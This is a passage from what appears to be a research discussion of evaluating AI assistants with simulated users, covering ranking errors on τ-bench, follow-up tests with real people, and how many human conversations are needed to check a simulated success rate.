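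Neither study of τ-bench had people use more than one assistant, so neither shows whether simulated users rank assistants in the right order. Results from the assistants trained by Suh and colleagues suggest that a role-playing user can get the order wrong or miss a difference between assistants. Testing with several simulated users would catch some of these errors, and reporting all the results would show when a ranking depends on the choice of user. But simulated users can share a fault, such as being too polite, so a ranking they agree on still has to be checked with people.

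Tests with real people are needed to support claims about how often an assistant will succeed in use, whether its users will find it helpful, and how well it will serve a particular group. The participants should belong to the group the claim is about and, ideally, have their own goals.

Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing assistants broadly in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard ones. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) follows a similar plan for *Overcooked*. It pairs programs with one another in five kitchens, then with programs that imitate people, and finally with real people in two kitchens.

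How many conversations with real people are needed to check a simulation depends on the claim. A hundred would measure a success rate of 63.6% to within about 9 points either way. That would be enough to detect a 14-point overstatement of success, the largest by any simulated user in Zhou and colleagues' study, but not to tell which of two similar assistants is better.
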